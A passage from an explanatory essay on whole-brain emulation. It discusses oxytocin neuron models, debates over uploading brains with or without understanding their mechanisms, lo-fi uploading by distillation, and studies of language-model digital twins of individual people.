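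The most important concerns the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron normally receives signals. In oxytocin cells the dendrites also release oxytocin. They lie side by side in bundles, and oxytocin from one dendrite excites the other cells in its bundle. Each model neuron has two dendrites in different bundles, so activity can spread from bundle to bundle. The model represents oxytocin's effect as a change in the threshold $T_i$ at which neuron *i* fires:

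$$T_i = T_0 + T_{fast,i} + T_{slow,i} - T_{OT,i}$$

$T_0$ is a constant. The next two terms make the cell harder to fire after it has been active, and $T_{OT,i}$ makes it easier to fire when its neighbours release oxytocin. The mechanisms work on very different timescales.

| Mechanism | Effect in the model | Time constant |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery after each spike, $T_{fast}$ | briefly raises the threshold | 12.5 ms |
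| Recovery after intense firing, $T_{slow}$ | limits the height and length of a burst | 2 s |
| Oxytocin from neighbouring dendrites, $T_{OT}$ | lowers the threshold by up to 25 mV | 1 s |
| Endocannabinoids, the body's own cannabis-like molecules | weaken incoming signals by up to 60% | 6 s |
| Priming of the dendrites by suckling | makes stored oxytocin available for release | 400 s |

Priming is the slowest. The amount of oxytocin that a dendrite has ready for release, $r$, changes as follows:

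$$\frac{dr}{dt} = k_p - \frac{r}{\tau_r} - \rho$$

Suckling adds to the store at a rate $k_p$, which is zero when no pups are feeding. The store slowly decays with time constant $\tau_r$, and the dendrite releases oxytocin at a rate $\rho$. Release happens only when spikes come less than 50 milliseconds apart, and each such spike releases at most 4.5% of the store.

With 100 units in store, one of these spikes lowers the thresholds of neighbouring cells by 2.25 mV. An ordinary synaptic input in the model has a larger effect, 4 mV, but it fades in about 11 milliseconds. The oxytocin effect takes about a second to fade, so the effects of repeated releases add up.

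Between bursts, the spikes are usually too far apart to release much oxytocin. As the stores fill, a few neighbouring cells eventually happen to fire quickly together. The oxytocin they release makes them fire faster still, which releases more oxytocin, and the burst spreads through the network without any particular cell leading it. Afterwards, the endocannabinoids keep the cells quiet for up to 20 seconds.

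The model produced bursts of 50 to 70 spikes about every four minutes, but only when Rossoni and colleagues simulated suckling. It also reproduced a strange feature of the real reflex, in which extra excitation can stop the bursts by draining the stores, and extra inhibition can start them. In real rats, injecting GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, can trigger bursts. The team had tuned the model to match spike timing and burst shape and then fixed its settings, so the match with these odd effects is better evidence for the mechanism than the bursts themselves.

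### What the oxytocin work says about debugging

A copy of a mother rat's brain that lacked dendritic release could look healthy. Its oxytocin cells could still fire irregularly at one to three spikes a second, as real ones do between bursts. The fault would show only during suckling, and other cues from the pups might not reveal it. In *Dynamic modulation of pulsatile activities of oxytocin neurons in lactating wild-type mice*, Yaguchi, Hagihara and colleagues (2023) put pups in a wire mesh enclosure where seven mother mice could see, hear and smell them but not feed them. The mothers' oxytocin neurons produced no pulses until the pups came out.

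Someone who noticed the missing bursts might try adding excitation, but that can make the problem worse. Adding dendritic release without priming wouldn't help either, because the model needs both.

Understanding the mechanism made some faults easier to trace. In rats, a few oxytocin cells fall silent during milk ejection while the others fire in bursts. Rossoni and colleagues reproduced this by removing the oxytocin receptors from some model cells. Oxytocin no longer excited these cells, but endocannabinoids still suppressed their incoming signals.

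The history is weaker evidence for Byrnes's own route than it first appears. Researchers knew early on what the bursts were for, but they took decades to find out what the parts did, including that dendrites release oxytocin and that suckling primes them. Hanson's route requires those discoveries, so the example shows that his route is hard. But researchers still had to make them despite knowing the purpose of the bursts.

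Byrnes would answer that a reverse-engineered upload doesn't need the mechanism. Its program could release a pulse of oxytocin every few minutes during suckling. This would give the right behaviour in ordinary conditions, but it would miss the effects of extra excitation and inhibition unless someone added them. This approach also works only for parts of the brain whose function is already clear.

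Much of the detail in the 2008 model was also unnecessary for producing bursts. In *Bifurcations of Emergent Bursting in a Neuronal Network*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2012) cut the model from ten variables per neuron to four by removing the endocannabinoids, both kinds of recovery after firing, and the rule that only closely spaced spikes release oxytocin. They then averaged over the whole network and described it with two variables, the spike threshold and the oxytocin store. This model still produced bursts, and it still stopped bursting when excitation rose too high.

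This supports the view that a copy can leave out a great deal. However, Wu and colleagues tested the variables of a model that already worked to find out what they could discard. The simpler network also fired faster than the original, even with weaker input. They concluded that the 2008 model had shortcomings, although it fitted the experimental data. It could burst with very few or weakly connected cells, which they thought unlikely in a real brain. Fifteen years after the model appeared, Yaguchi and colleagues still described the mechanisms behind the bursts as poorly understood.

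### Slow chemistry and unusual synapses

Byrnes also gives the example of an animal that eats something new, becomes sick hours later, and can learn to avoid that taste. He reports that Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found a likely mechanism in the insular cortex, a region involved in taste. A new taste sets off two chemical changes in neurons there, which begin 15 to 30 minutes later. One lasts until about three hours after the taste and the other until about eight. Signals connected with nausea presumably interact with these changes to produce the aversion.

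A researcher who tested such a neuron in a dish might assume its behaviour depends only on the past few seconds. The same input would then give different outputs on different days for no visible reason. Byrnes suspects that many other abilities depend on similarly slow changes. He thinks, for instance, that people more easily recall an idea they were using three hours ago than one they last thought about yesterday.

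Slow chemistry doesn't rule out Hanson's approach. The neuron still follows a local rule, but its state includes the chemical changes as well as its voltage. If researchers measure those chemicals, they can predict the neuron's response without knowing that the response has anything to do with food poisoning. But they first have to discover which chemicals to measure.

The thalamus, a relay region deep in the brain, contains synapses where three neurons meet instead of two. One of the three sends its signal out through a dendrite. A model built on the assumption that every signal passes from one cell's axon to another cell's dendrite would misrepresent these synapses. Fixing the model would be straightforward once someone noticed the error, but Byrnes suspects that the brain contains many more such oddities. He also mentions astrocytes, non-neural cells that help set the daily rhythm of movement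 through genes whose activity rises and falls over hours.

Byrnes is more worried about receptors. Modellers can fairly easily describe the ones that open a channel as soon as a transmitter arrives, but others, called metabotropic receptors, start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell. He says this chain can affect almost anything, including how the neuron learns, which genes it uses and how much neuropeptide it makes, over almost any length of time. A bottom-up model would need the right chain for every kind of neuron that has such receptors.

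The oxytocin receptor belongs to this group. Maier, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond lactation*, describe how it sets off reactions that differ between cell types and eventually change gene activity. One pathway that oxytocin activates in the muscle cells of the womb responds very steeply, and they suggest that it may do the same in the brain. A standard equation for such responses is

$$R = \frac{x^n}{K^n + x^n}$$

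where $x$ is the strength of the signal, $K$ is the strength that gives half the maximum response, and $n$ sets the steepness. Maier and colleagues give a value of $n$ between 4 and 5 for this pathway. If $n$ is 4 and the true signal equals $K$, the response is 50% of its maximum. A model that underestimates the signal by a fifth gives only 29%. But if the true signal is twice $K$, the same error changes the response only from 94% to 87%. Steep reactions therefore magnify some of a model's errors and hide others, and a modeller needs to know where on the curve a cell normally sits.

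### Counting the parts

Hanson's route saves work if there are far fewer kinds of low-level part to measure than kinds of working circuit to understand, but Byrnes suspects that the two numbers are about equal.

He also argues that *M* is at most in the hundreds or low thousands, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and these have to specify how the brain works while also building the rest of the body. If *N* is similar, measuring every part would take about as long as understanding every circuit.

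The limit on genes applies to parts as well as circuits, however, so Hanson's side also has some reason to think that their catalogue would be finite and manageable. Even if *N* equals *M*, measuring cells could take much less work than understanding circuits. Measuring a cell is a repetitive task that machines can partly take over, and machine learning could fit a model to each cell's recordings without anyone knowing what the cell was for. Understanding a circuit can take a research group decades.

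Parts that look different may also share a common design. *Mathematical modelling of the oxytocin and vasopressin secretory system* describes a model of how neurons release vasopressin, a hormone that controls the body's water balance. The modellers adapted it to oxytocin neurons mainly by weakening two kinds of feedback from calcium and making release depend on the square of the calcium level instead of the cube, then fitted the new settings to laboratory experiments. Rossoni and colleagues expect that dendrites release neuropeptides in many parts of the brain. If so, studying this unusual mechanism in one part would help with others.

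Models of single cells can succeed even when nobody knows the purpose of the cells' behavior. *A Predictive, Quantitative Model of Spiking Activity and Stimulus-Secretion Coupling* (Maícas-Royo, Leng and MacGregor, 2018) combines models of an oxytocin neuron's spikes, its hormone release and the hormone's removal from the blood, and reproduces the results of a wide variety of published experiments. Vasopressin neurons fire in long runs separated by silences. MacGregor writes in *Phasic spiking in vasopressin neurons* that researchers know many parts of the mechanism but "don't have a satisfactory *why* yet".

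All these models came from years of work on cells that researchers already knew well. Fitting models in bulk would be faster, but a fitted model is only reliable under conditions like those in its training data. A machine-learning system trained on ten-minute recordings could not learn about a chemical change that lasts eight hours. Researchers would have to collect much longer recordings, under many conditions, before they knew which conditions mattered.

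### Parts that keep changing

Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, made a related argument in The New York Times in October 2015. In the extract in Hot Air's *Will you ever be able to upload your brain?*, he points out that dendrites differ in shape and molecular make-up, and so respond differently to the same input. Axons differ in speed and reliability. These parts and the synapses keep adapting to the signals they receive, partly to store what the animal learns and partly to keep the brain stable and prevent seizures. Chemicals from the brainstem and hormones from the body also alter them constantly, and the parts differ in how strongly they respond.

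A copy can't simply give each synapse a fixed strength. To run it for longer than a moment, researchers would need to know how the molecular machinery in each part of the brain changes that part. Miller thought learning this could take thousands or even millions of years, but he saw no reason in principle why someone couldn't eventually do it.

He also suggested that a copy might not need every molecular detail, because "given enough structure, the rest might be self-correcting". That would make the task easier. The oxytocin model gives a small example. When its cells receive more excitation, they produce more endocannabinoids, which weaken the incoming signals. Within a certain range, the rate of bursting therefore hardly depends on the strength of the input, and a modeller could get the input somewhat wrong without much effect. Outside that range the bursts stop, and the range is narrower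 without endocannabinoids.

Self-correction needs the right feedback rules, though, so it reduces the number of values researchers have to measure more than the number of mechanisms they have to know. Feedback that keeps neurons at a healthy level of activity could stabilize a copied brain without restoring the synaptic strengths that held someone's memories.

The Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes research on preserving brains for possible revival, replied to Miller in *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* (2015). It treats his list as things to add to the model, and sees no reason why future models couldn't include hormones, changing synapses and chemical signals if they turn out to matter. It also argues that the brain is noisy and has a lot of redundancy, so it is unlikely to depend on the state of single molecules. The foundation's president, Kenneth Hayworth,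 compares the effort needed to a moon shot lasting decades.

Noise is a reasonable argument that a copy doesn't need every molecule, since a brain that relied on such detail would keep making mistakes. It is a weaker argument for leaving out the average amount of a receptor at a synapse, because that average can stay steady while individual molecules fluctuate. Adding each missing factor also requires someone to find out how it works, which is the task Miller expected to take so long. Neither side gives a calculation that would justify an estimate of decades or millions of years.

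Hayworth (2015), in *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, also objects to the claim that scientists have already shown a map of connections to be insufficient. He has a point about memory, because failing to show that a map is enough doesn't prove that it isn't. But a bare map is plainly not enough to run a simulation.

### Moods that the connectome leaves out

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum asks whether reproducing a person's connectome, the wiring diagram of their brain, would reproduce their mind, including their intelligence, personality and experience. His argument starts from the appeal of brain emulation, the hope of copying a mind without first understanding it. He thinks this hope depends on the wiring diagram capturing everything that matters. His argument doesn't rely on any theory of how the brain stores thoughts.

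A connectome, the wiring diagram of a brain, leaves out serotonin, dopamine, neuropeptides and hormones. These substances can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a whole circuit. In *C. elegans* they act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can quickly make a person calm, excited or sleepy, probably without altering the connectome. Being calm or excited is a psychological state, so Mandelbaum concludes that a connectome alone probably doesn't determine a person's psychology.

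This leaves supporters of emulation with two options. They can accept that consciousness depends on the brain's particular biological materials, in which case a digital copy wouldn't have it. Or they can say that a mind depends on how its parts work, but that the relevant parts are smaller than neurons. Mandelbaum calls this option subneural functionalism. He thinks it would remove most of emulation's advantage, because making a copy would require far more data and knowledge.

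He adds that a copy without feelings might not want anything, since desire seems to involve feeling a certain way. On many theories, a creature with no desires can't have beliefs either, because a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to cause action. Such copies would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to motivate. Getting them to do anything would require understanding their mechanisms, which emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

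Mandelbaum's argument works well against copying the connectome alone, but most experts at the Oxford workshop already expected to need more than that. Mandelbaum also assumes that needing more data means needing more understanding, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom expect a more detailed simulation to need less theory.

A copy doesn't necessarily have to represent every molecule of an important chemical. Oxytocin cells store their hormone in tiny packets called vesicles, each holding about 85,000 molecules, but Rossoni and colleagues represented the hormone's effect on each neuron with a single term in the threshold. Moods may be harder to capture, but if a modest number of chemical levels were enough, subneural functionalism would make emulation more laborious without making it hopeless. The argument about desire assumes that the copy lacks feelings, which supporters of emulation deny. Mandelbaum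 himself doesn't conclude that uploading is impossible.

### Required in principle, in practice or for checking

None of these critics shows that making a working copy without understanding it is impossible, which is one possible reading of their claim. The working copy of the 6502 chip counts against that reading. A very lucky guess at every rule in a brain would also produce a working copy.

Byrnes makes the more modest claim that nobody will, in practice, make a working copy of a brain without understanding its mechanisms. His claim depends on facts that could change, such as how many kinds of part the brain has, what it costs to measure each one, and how much of a living brain researchers can record. Better recordings would weaken his debugging argument, because a team could then find faults by comparing the copy with the recordings. Cheaper automated experiments would help people trying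 to copy a brain without understanding it, but also people trying to understand its circuits, since both need data.

The last possibility is that people can build a copy without understanding it but need understanding to tell whether it has worked. Linssen and Koene, in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose using tests of what a copy can do to decide how much detail it needs. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Buice similarly proposed that a simulated piece of rat cortex has enough detail if its responses match those of living tissue to the precision experimenters need.

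Someone still has to choose the tests and decide which differences matter. In the oxytocin model, the order in which neurons join a burst changes at random from one burst to the next, and their starting times vary by about a fifth of a second, so a copy that got the order wrong would lose nothing. But if a copy's cells each burst at the right rate, but spread over a minute, it might never release enough oxytocin at once to deliver any milk. A cell-by-cell comparison of average firing rates could miss that fault, and an exact comparison of spike times would reject both copies. Physiologists can tell which copy would work because they know that the hormone has to arrive in a pulse. Nobody yet has a comparably clear account of which features of the activity a copy must reproduce for most of the human cortex.

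## The view that behaviour can be copied without the brain

Hanson and Byrnes both start from the brain's parts and disagree about how well researchers need to understand them. A proposal called lo-fi uploading would instead copy behaviour directly, without modelling those parts. Researchers would record a very large amount of data on what an animal or person senses and does, then train an artificial neural network to respond in the same way. They would not have to work out the rule a neuron follows, because training would find some set of rules that produces the right behaviour.

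Jacob Cannell, the writer Gwern Branwen and others developed the idea at a workshop near Oxford in May 2023. The Foresight Institute's report on the event, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), describes their plan for a mouse and puts its cost at around $10 million. One member of the group, replying to Byrnes, agreed that building a brain from accurate models of its parts looks far too complex and expensive, and concluded that researchers should skip that work.

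### How distillation works

An artificial neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In distillation, engineers train one network, the student, to imitate another system, the teacher. They usually do this to copy a large network into a small one that takes less computation to run. In lo-fi uploading, the teacher is a living animal.

At each moment of the recording, the student receives what the animal has sensed and done so far, and gives a probability to each thing the animal might do next. The computer then looks up what the animal really did and calculates a penalty. Over the whole recording, a standard form of the penalty is

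$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_{1:t},\, a_{1:t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $a_t$ is the animal's action at time $t$, $s_{1:t}$ is everything it has sensed up to then, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student gave to the action. If the mouse turned left, the penalty is 0.69 if the student had given that action a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it had given it 0.9. The computer works out how changing each weight slightly would affect the total penalty, adjusts all the weights a little to lower it, and repeats this many times.

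Training of this kind can recover some of the teacher's structure. For example, a mouse's behaviour depends on how hungry it is, so a student that predicts the behaviour well needs some internal quantity that rises the longer the mouse goes without food. But this quantity may work quite differently from hunger in a mouse's brain, as long as it leads to the same predictions.

An animal is a less convenient teacher than another network. Engineers can test a teacher network in any situation they like and read its probability of turning left, say 0.7, directly. With a mouse, they see only which way it turns, so estimating that probability to within five percentage points would take about 320 similar choices, and the mouse would be learning and ageing in the meantime.

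### The mouse experiment

The group's plan for a mouse has five main steps.

1. Keep the mouse in an enclosure with cameras and sensors on the walls and on the animal, and record its whole life.
2. Build a simulated enclosure and a simulated mouse body. The simulation has to be differentiable, which means that the computer can calculate how a small change in any weight would change the simulated mouse's movements.
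3. Train a network to control the simulated body until it behaves as the real mouse did.
4. Scan the mouse's brain and train a second network to predict the first network's weights from the scan.
5. Combine the two networks, so that researchers can make an upload from recordings, a scan or both.

Parts of this already exist for chicks. Justin Wood at Indiana University raises them from hatching and controls everything they see, and can then train AI models on the same visual input.

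According to Foresight Institute, the researchers plan to test the model of a two-year-old mouse by comparing its reactions to new tasks with the mouse's own. A network that had only memorised the recording would probably fail.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a second proposal for copying a human by imitation, points out that the recording has to include everything in the outside world that influences the behaviour. The same is true for the mouse. If it freezes because it smells something the sensors miss, the student can only learn that mice sometimes freeze at random.

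Predicting weights from a scan would be much harder than the first three steps. The second network learns from examples, and each mouse supplies only one, so the researchers would need many mice with both a lifetime of recordings and a scan. Two networks can also have different weights but behave identically, for instance when two units in a network are swapped along with all their connections. This means there is no single correct set of weights to predict from a scan, unless the researchers find a way to align the networks.

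Scans are also expensive. Asimov Press reports a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse's whole brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the traced neurons by hand another $7–21 billion. The imaging alone would cost 20 to 30 times the group's entire budget. The project summary from the Foresight Institute (2023) suggests scanning at high resolution only selectively, which would save money but leave the second network with less to learn from.

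### Why behaviour might be enough

The group calls its goal functional equivalence, using the term loosely to mean that the copy responds to any situation as the original would, whatever happens inside the copy.

If responding in the same way is all that matters, most molecular detail is irrelevant. The proteins at a synapse affect behaviour only through many intermediate steps, and many different arrangements of proteins would produce the same behaviour. A modeller who works upwards from the proteins has to get every step right, whereas distillation trains a model directly on the behaviour. Any error that affects behaviour in the recorded situations therefore adds to the training penalty. Training reduces the error without anyone having to find its cause, which avoids much of Byrnes's debugging problem.

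The group also cites networks trained on pictures with captions. People wrote the captions after looking at the pictures, so a network that learns to match captions to pictures has partly distilled human vision, without being given any data about the eye or the visual cortex. The example supports the view for abilities that people share and use constantly, but it is weaker support for copying an individual, because the captions came from huge numbers of people.

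Behaviour in rare situations is harder to copy from recordings. Laboratory mice fear the smell of some predators even if they have never met one. A recording of a mouse that lived its whole life in a safe enclosure contains nothing about this fear, so nothing would lead a student trained only on that recording to learn it. Recordings of other mice could show how a typical mouse responds, but not how this one would. The circuit for the fear is still in the mouse's brain, and a scan could in principle capture it.

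Some critics of lo-fi uploading also doubt that it would preserve consciousness, which a camera can't record. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one at a time doesn't answer this doubt, because a distilled network may not keep the brain's pattern of cause and effect.

### What a diary leaves out

Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to show what a record of behaviour lacks. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up a plausible answer. A true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Zanichelli and colleagues call the cause an information bottleneck, meaning that the diary contains far less information than it would take to specify the state of the brain that wrote it.

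*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used interviews that averaged 6,491 words. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten years of private messages, which came to 1,157,842 tokens (words or parts of words). By comparison, a complete record of someone who wrote or said 10,000 words a day for 70 years would contain about 256 million words.

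The calculation assumes 10 bits of information per word or token, which is generous because readers can often guess the next word. For the brain, it assumes 10¹⁴ synapses, each storing 1 to 5 bits in its strength. None of these figures comes from measuring a particular person.

| Record | Size | Approximate bits |
|---|---|---|
| One interview | 6,491 words | 6.5 × 10⁴ |
| Ten years of messages | 1,157,842 tokens | 1.2 × 10⁷ |
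| Everything said or written in 70 years | 256 million words | 2.6 × 10⁹ |
| Synapses, at 1 bit each | 10¹⁴ synapses | 10¹⁴ |
| Synapses, at 5 bits each | 10¹⁴ synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ |

On these assumptions, the synapses hold roughly 40,000 to 200,000 times as much information as a complete record of a lifetime's words, so no amount of training on the words could recover all the synaptic strengths.

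A lifetime of words may be enough to recover what matters, even though it holds far less information than the synapses. Many synaptic strengths may be noise, or may serve functions such as balance that have little to do with personality. A language model also already encodes a lot about people in general, so a person's words only have to supply how that person differs. If those differences amounted to a hundred-thousandth of the information in the synapses, a lifetime of words would be about large enough to hold them.

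Some kinds of recording would not have this gap in bits. Two years of video at a million bits a second comes to about 6 × 10¹³ bits. If a mouse has 10¹² synapses with 5 bits each, the video holds over ten times as many bits as the synapses. Most of it, however, shows bedding, walls and a sleeping mouse. The copy is limited by how much the recording reveals about the causes of behaviour, and a memory that never affects what the mouse does on camera leaves no trace, however long the video is.

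### Predicting people's answers

Nobody has done the mouse experiment, but several groups have used language models to imitate particular people. These imitations, often called digital twins, use far less data than lo-fi uploading requires. Most are general-purpose models given some information about a person and prompted to answer as that person would.

Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. They repeated the tests two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were. Park and colleagues first released the study in November 2024 and have since rerun it with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. The accuracies below are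 for 150 survey questions whose answers the model did not have.

| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

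The original study became known for an accuracy of 85%, which is the simulations' accuracy divided by people's own consistency, as Peng, Gui and colleagues explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). Giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% by the same measure, so the 85% makes the copies sound more individual than they were. It is fairer to say that, in the new results, the interview gets the model halfway from the score for the most common answer to the person's own consistency, and the interview and survey together get it two thirds of the way.

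Nobody gives the same answers every time, so it is reasonable to treat a person's own consistency as the limit on how closely a copy can match them. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) argues that the best copy of a person would differ from the original only as the original would have differed from itself.

Some of the accuracy comes from answers already in the transcript. The interviews contain direct answers to about one survey question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Longer interviews added little accuracy. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

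The economic games are a harder test because they show what people do with money, not just what they say about themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by 0.21. The two-hour interview therefore helped the model a lot in predicting people's opinions but did not help it predict how they would play. This counts against the hope that one kind of behaviour will reveal the structure behind another, although a lo-fi upload would train on a far wider range of behaviour.

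Peng and colleagues tested how well digital twins predict people's answers to new questions. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' and people's answers across individuals, which shows whether people who score higher tend to have twins that score higher.

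| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers instead of 14 demographic facts made no significant difference to accuracy, but it did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and people's real ones. Suppose two people rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while one given all their answers might answer 3 and 5. Both models are one point out each time, but only the second puts the two people in the right order. The correlation was still only 0.2, which is weak. The twins' answers were also closer to those the model gave without any personal information than to those of the people they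 were supposed to copy.

That last result may already be out of date. In Park and colleagues' rerun, simulations given the interview and survey agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. The newer model may explain the different result, though changing the model made little difference in Peng and colleagues' tests, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another possible reason is that their questions were less like the information given to the twins.

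Ordinary writing seems to be a poorer source than interviews. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models people's Facebook posts and had them answer a 60-question personality test as each person. Access to the posts didn't consistently make the models' answers more accurate, adding more posts didn't reliably help, and the models were least accurate for people with very high or low scores. GPT-4 did better when given the person's actual personality scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism, so much of its difficulty was in inferring personality from the posts. The models tested are all old, and current ones may do better.

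### Copies that friends have to recognise

A copy can match a person's survey answers without sounding like them, so other researchers have asked friends to judge. Guo and colleagues built several copies from one volunteer's ten-year message archive. For each question, judges ranked the volunteer's real reply, mixed in with the copies' replies, by how likely each was to come from the volunteer. Five strangers given only a basic profile often preferred a copy's reply. Seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years chose the real reply most often.

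Fine-tuning, which means further training of a model's weights on the volunteer's messages, captured the volunteer's style in casual chat, but letting the model look up old messages worked better for opinions and preferences. Fine-tuning is the closer of the two methods to distillation, and here it reproduced the volunteer's style better than their opinions. However, the model had only 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

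Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested an AI copy of the lead author in live conversation. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro his autobiography, a personality profile and access to 434,085 messages from his private chats. Friends who had known him for two to thirteen years chatted with two anonymous players for up to ten minutes and chose the one they thought was him. The friends didn't know that an AI was involved.

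The copy played ten games against another friend who was pretending to be the author, and the judges chose the copy in seven. It played twenty games against the author himself and fooled the judges in seven. With so few games, neither result can be distinguished from chance. The test is also not very sensitive. When Wellyanto and colleagues ran it with people only, judges picked out the real friend in 17 of 30 games, which can't be distinguished from chance either.

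The rules made the copy's task easier. Players had to discuss an invented problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and the organisers discouraged questions about shared memories because the answers would have exposed the copy. According to the diary example, a copy should fail such questions. In one game the author mentioned New Orleans, and the judge recognised him because they had been to a bachelor party there. The copy saw the same exchange but made no use of it. It had been instructed not to invent facts and rarely did, but it seldom used the ones it had. Judges also noticed that it overused his emojis and didn't push back when someone insulted him.

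### Adding recordings of the brain

Training a model on recordings of brain activity as well as behaviour could help it capture why someone acts as they do. Two people may give the same answer for different reasons, and a model trained only on the answer cannot tell them apart. If the model must also predict their brain activity, it has to distinguish between them wherever that activity differs.

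*WBE and DRL* describes this as a middle way between copying a brain's neurons and training a network on behaviour alone. The student network would also learn from eye movements, electrical signals from the scalp (EEG) or brain scans that track blood flow (fMRI). These methods are safe for people, but they blur together the activity of huge numbers of neurons. In animals, researchers can record single cells. Mitelut's *Lo-fi Approaches for Uploading* proposes combining such recordings with detailed records of natural behaviour, and describes a New York University project that has captured rodents' behaviour for weeks at a time.

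Watching neurons more closely doesn't always reveal how they affect each other. If neurons A and B always fire together just before neuron C, a recording can't show whether A, B or both make C fire. An experimenter can find out by silencing A. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's settings, and recommend experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off. Researchers can do this with light in genetically modified animals, but they couldn't do it throughout a living person's brain.

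Activity recordings also miss whatever the brain isn't using at the time. A childhood memory that the person doesn't recall during the recording may leave no sign in the activity, just as it leaves none in a diary. If the memory is stored in the brain's physical structure, only the scan in the group's fourth step could supply it, and a network would then have to learn to interpret that structure.

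## The view that a digital copy lacks something the living brain has

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that a copy running on a computer wouldn't be the same mind, even if the scan were perfect and the copy ran on the right rules. They make two claims, which need separate evidence. One is that living tissue does things that a digital computer can't reproduce, or can't reproduce with a practical amount of computing power, so the copy would sooner or later behave differently. The other is that the copy would have different experiences, or none, even if it behaved exactly as the original would have.

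Objections of both kinds vary in strength. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts objections by whether they leave digital consciousness possible, make it impractical, or rule it out.

### What changes physically

A neuron's voltage changes continuously, but a digital computer recalculates it in steps. In the fly model's equation, a voltage that gets no further input falls to 36.8% of its starting height above rest after 20 milliseconds. The simplest method of calculating this gives 35.8% with steps of one millisecond and 36.7% with steps of a tenth of a millisecond, which requires ten times as much calculation.

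Neurons also act at the same time, while a processor updates them one after another. If a program updates neuron A and then uses A's new voltage to update neuron B, B reacts one step too early. Programmers avoid this by computing every new voltage from the old ones before replacing any. If two spikes fall within the same step, the program loses their order unless it stores the exact time of each.

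Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks that brains and computers differ more deeply in how they relate to time. He points out in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that an algorithm is the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between its steps, whereas a living cell decays unless it keeps working. This difference doesn't affect the behaviour of a copy in a simulated world, because the copy's clock is just another number in the program. But a copy that controlled a real body would have to keep up with that body.

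Brains are noisy, partly because ion channels open at random. Engineers design digital circuits to suppress noise, which takes energy. A modeller therefore has to add the noise back using random numbers, and needs to know how much to add and where.

Some signals don't travel along the brain's wiring. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) mentions electromagnetic fields, which may influence how neurons fire, and nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes through cell membranes. Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that a silicon replacement would have to detect nitric oxide in more places than is feasible.

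A rough calculation makes simulating this look less hopeless. A grid with a point every 10 micrometres would cover a 1.2-litre brain with about 1.2 × 10¹² points, around a hundredth of the number of synapses. A point every micrometre would require 1.2 × 10¹⁵ points, about ten times the number of synapses. The computation needed therefore depends on how finely the concentration varies, which experimenters can measure.

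Seth's other main example comes from the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons seem to fire spikes to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. Seth concludes that a perfect silicon replacement would need a metabolism too. That seems too strong if the replacement only has to match the neuron's behaviour. To fire whenever the neuron would have fired, it needs a number for the level of by-products and a rule for how they build up, but not the by-products themselves.

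### A circuit that used the quirks of its chip

All these effects are already known. Adrian Thompson's experiments at Sussex in the 1990s show what can happen when a system relies on a physical effect that nobody knows about.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a chip that engineers can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. He worked with a 10 × 10 corner of its grid of logic cells. A string of 1,800 bits fixed what each cell did and which of its neighbours it took signals from. The circuit had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The tones' cycles lasted 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, but the circuit had no clock and each cell passed on its signal within five billionths of a second, so it was hard to see how the cells could measure anything so slow.

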